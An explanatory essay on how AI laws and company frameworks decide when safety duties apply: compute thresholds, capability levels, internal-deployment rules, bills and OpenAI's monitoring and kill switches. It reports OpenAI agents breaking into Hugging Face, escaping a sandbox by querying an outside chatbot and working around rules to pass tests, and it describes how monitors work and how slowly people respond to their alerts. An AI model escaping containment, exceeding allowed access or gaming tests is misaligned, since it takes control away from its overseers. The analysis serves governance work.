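The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model trained on ten trillion tokens would therefore pass the EU threshold at about 170 billion parameters and California's at about 1.7 trillion. The research model, at a steady 5 × 10^24 operations a day, passes the EU threshold on day 2 and California's on day 20.

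A developer can work out those dates before it switches anything on, which it couldn't do with any test of ability. People also don't have to agree on how dangerous the model is.

But the number of operations measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. In three years it will take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. The count also doesn't reflect how much computing power the company later uses to run the model, or what scaffold the company puts around it.

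A developer can continue a training run that passes either figure but takes on duties, such as keeping a plan for managing severe risks. Under SB 53, most of these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The research model could therefore exceed the European figure fiftyfold and still not be subject to the rules that figure triggers.

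### What the companies test for

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a company or law, that requires new safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains two thresholds relevant to agents.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Much of this threshold depends on what people have given the system rather than on the system itself, so a company could cross it by connecting an existing model to more of its infrastructure. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about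 their own safety. For systems that cross it, the company promises to describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in a Risk Report every three to six months.

The other threshold is for AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend points to further acceleration.

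Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In April Anthropic clarified that it meant this, not doubled output per researcher, which would be much easier to reach. In July it added that AI must raise the overall pace, not just maintain it. If the pace would have halved without AI, and AI only restored it to its old rate, the threshold would not be crossed.

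METR's October assessment shows how hard the threshold is to apply. Its main estimate was close to a doubling, but other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so the same data could put the company above or below the threshold. Anthropic had noticed this difficulty in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an older version of the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

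Crossing the line would also change less than it once would have. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirement, a strong argument that models have not acquired dangerous goals and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, is now a recommendation that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. On its own, it plans ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and alignment assessments. It must also get an outside review if its report on a model past the line leaves out important information. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor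 is close behind, or if its safeguards don't yet match those of its competitors at that level and it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained the risk.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but neither promise to delay covers a close race in which some rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic's argument is about.

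The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. Evidence could be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then has experts examine the model more closely. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice.

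OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment and for a Critical model during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Critical level could therefore, in principle, apply to the research model on day 60. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, when it gave Astra that rating for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring of Astra weeks earlier, based on preliminary evidence.

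The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack got no such treatment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A safeguard that applies only at a measured level of ability fails when the developer underestimates the model. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, but it still applied the existing thresholds when it rated Astra two weeks later.

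Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, sets thresholds that the company calls critical capability levels. The previous version, from September 2025, had one level for AI that had sped up AI progress well beyond its historical rate and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It treated misalignment separately, based on whether a model had enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control. Version 3.1 merges the two subjects and adds "tracked" levels to help the company spot potential risks.

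Google tests for these levels with early-warning evaluations, then assesses more broadly whether the risk is acceptable. A model that reaches one of the levels needs a safety case review before outside launch. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk enough. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models at its advanced AI-research levels, but a model in limited internal use could still be outside the rule. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin and objects that Google still mostly judges itself.

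None of the three now has a simple threshold for autonomy, though two of them used to. Anthropic's first policy had one for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" as a category, and the 2025 version moved long-range autonomy to a list of research subjects. Both companies were selling agents by 2025, so a threshold for autonomy would have applied to their ordinary products. A threshold for AI research ability is more useful if the main fear is runaway progress, but less useful for the research model, which could break out of a sandbox without being good at research.

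Another limit of ability tests is that they show what a model can do when asked, but only indirectly what it will do when it gets stuck. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Most laws regulate such internal use only indirectly.

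### Legal duties before release

Three sets of rules address internal use directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep a safety framework covering a model's whole life and to report serious incidents at any stage.

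*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these rules, as they stood in January, with a bill then before Congress and finds three gaps.

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively". The New York act has the same problem. The EU Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts one that exists only for scientific research and development. If a model starts as an experiment and gradually takes on staff's everyday work, there is no obvious date on which it stops being exempt, and it could stay exempt throughout.

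Kwon and Casper also found that the rules are written for a finished product. Customers want stable versions, but a company can retrain an internal model, connect it to new programs and let it direct other models without announcing a new version. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. California and New York don't define which changes require an update between periodic reports.

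Their third gap is a lack of information about internal models. When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and rival companies learn something about it. Outsiders don't learn about an internal model this way, so a regulator would need to know about it already to ask the right questions. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. The state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and they don't assign anyone to check the summaries. New York does require developers to register, but registration only identifies the developers, not the systems they are running.

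Incident reporting deadlines do little to fill this gap, because they run from when the developer finds out. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. OpenAI took about ten weeks from its agents' first message to realise that they had attacked Hugging Face, then told the public within a day, so neither deadline would have led to earlier disclosure. California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without either, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

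Companies can also read their duties narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, applies to its released models and "in some cases" to the risk that internal models circumvent oversight.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, addresses the same problem, that rules built around release may not deal with what happens in the weeks or months before it. The paper proposes one standard report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. The report would cover two threats, an AI that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses one, and assess means, motive and opportunity for each. METR used the same headings in its search for rogue deployments. A company would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue why that was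 safe.

This would make the timing much less vague, since the duty would depend on the model rather than on a date. It would also give regulators comparable answers from different companies, though it would not show whether those answers were true. A report written when staff first get a model would also come after any trouble in training.

### Bills before Congress

Kwon and Casper examined a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would direct evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control. But its penalties would apply only once a company released a system, so the research model would never trigger them.

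Newer proposals go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which was law on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in where they act:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
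- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for what their models do to third parties unintentionally. It would also let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act is the most likely to cover the research model. An on-site evaluator might learn about day 60 from the staff, and a developer whose agents broke into another company could owe damages even though it never sold the model. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than the period from Mythos Preview's first internal use to the end of 2026.

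Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because it would forbid building such a system, not just releasing it, the ban would in principle apply before anyone used one.

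Definitions matter much more in a ban than in a reporting duty. If a company misjudges whether it must file a report, the result is some paperwork or a missing document, but the same mistake under a ban could make a useful product illegal or let a dangerous one through. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) argues that the ban's list of traits would cover systems people already use. Any list of traits that come in degrees, as autonomy and persistence do, carries that risk. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would then have to decide how much AI assistance turns ordinary research into self-improvement, a question Anthropic keeps rewording.

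### Checks that start earlier

Companies acted faster than Congress in late 2026, and some of their new measures respond to a model's behaviour rather than to the stage or score it reaches.

Since August, OpenAI has required constant monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors read signals inside the network as it produces each token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin estimates that this takes about 20% more computing power. That is a lot for a company short of processors, which helps explain why OpenAI hadn't been monitoring every model this way.

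日本時事新聞 reports that in the September escape, the monitors noticed within 15 minutes that an agent was sending questions to an outside chatbot. A person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on every researcher having written an off-switch into their own program. If the system fails, research jobs on frontier models also stop.

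For the research model, this is the first measure that allows a same-day response to what happens on day 60. It still depends on recognising the behaviour, and a 35-second stop saves little time if a person spends two hours deciding whether to use it.

OpenAI also reviews safety before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Before a model leaves isolation, staff test its alignment and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning, and they replay records of real programming work to see how it behaves. The reviews cover the safeguards as well as the model. They come too late to stop a model from escaping during training, so OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those in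 aviation, an aspiration.

A company's internal safety checks can work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, cites court testimony by the chair of OpenAI's safety committee that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. These requests became public only because of a lawsuit.

Anthropic's measures focus on who can see inside the company and when research may proceed. In October it gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Unlike a team that arrives weeks later, resident evaluators could hear about an escape while it was still happening. OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and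 Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait starts only when training ends, so it would not cover day 60. It is meant to give people time to find problems before the model helps build its successor, so it protects the next training run.

The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no incident prompted it. The delay takes effect before any of the four triggers could. But smaller-scale research continues, and Lifland and his colleagues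 at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days. They favour pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

All of these measures are voluntary. Amodei wants legislation on five of the same themes: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Without legislation, a company can drop a burdensome check as soon as a rival pulls ahead, as Anthropic's own argument about collective action implies.

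Microsoft has tried to put the limit in the model itself. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above ability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The code needs no trigger, since it would apply as soon as the model learned it. But Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and a revision is due to guide development from 2027. Rules alone also didn't stop OpenAI's agents, which had instructions to use only the intended flaw but worked around them when they faced tests with no honest way to pass. Writing down the right priority is easier than training a model to keep it on day 60, when the model may not have finished its safety training.

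### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in steps, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

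Perplexity is another way of writing the loss from pretraining:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with an average loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, which means it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. At a loss of 2.2, it is as if it were choosing among about nine. A lower loss means better predictions. Language models already predict text much better than people do, so the limits would have to be steps above human performance.

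Perplexity is useful as a trigger because it is a single number that a developer can calculate for every snapshot with little computation, so the trigger can apply during training, before anyone uses the model. It tracks results more closely than a count of operations does, because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if the computing power stays the same. Some evidence also links perplexity to ability. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data gained certain skills at about the same loss.

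Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection comes from how developers now make models. A coding agent's success depends on testing its work, recovering from mistakes and persisting, and a model can get much better at all of these without predicting ordinary web pages any better.

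Perplexity would also be easy to game. Suppose a model always gives the right next token a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.1. Its developer could add a step that lowers that probability to 0.5 and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens. Perplexity would rise to 2, but the right token would still be the most likely one, so a program that always picks the most likely token would produce the same answers. An evaluator with access to the system could find this step, but subtler methods, such as leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data, would be harder to prove.

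Kaplan's last objection, the most serious for anyone worried about agents, is that a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which rewards results. OpenAI's agents began probing for forbidden routes in this phase of training, and a limit on perplexity alone would not restrict how much of it a company could do.
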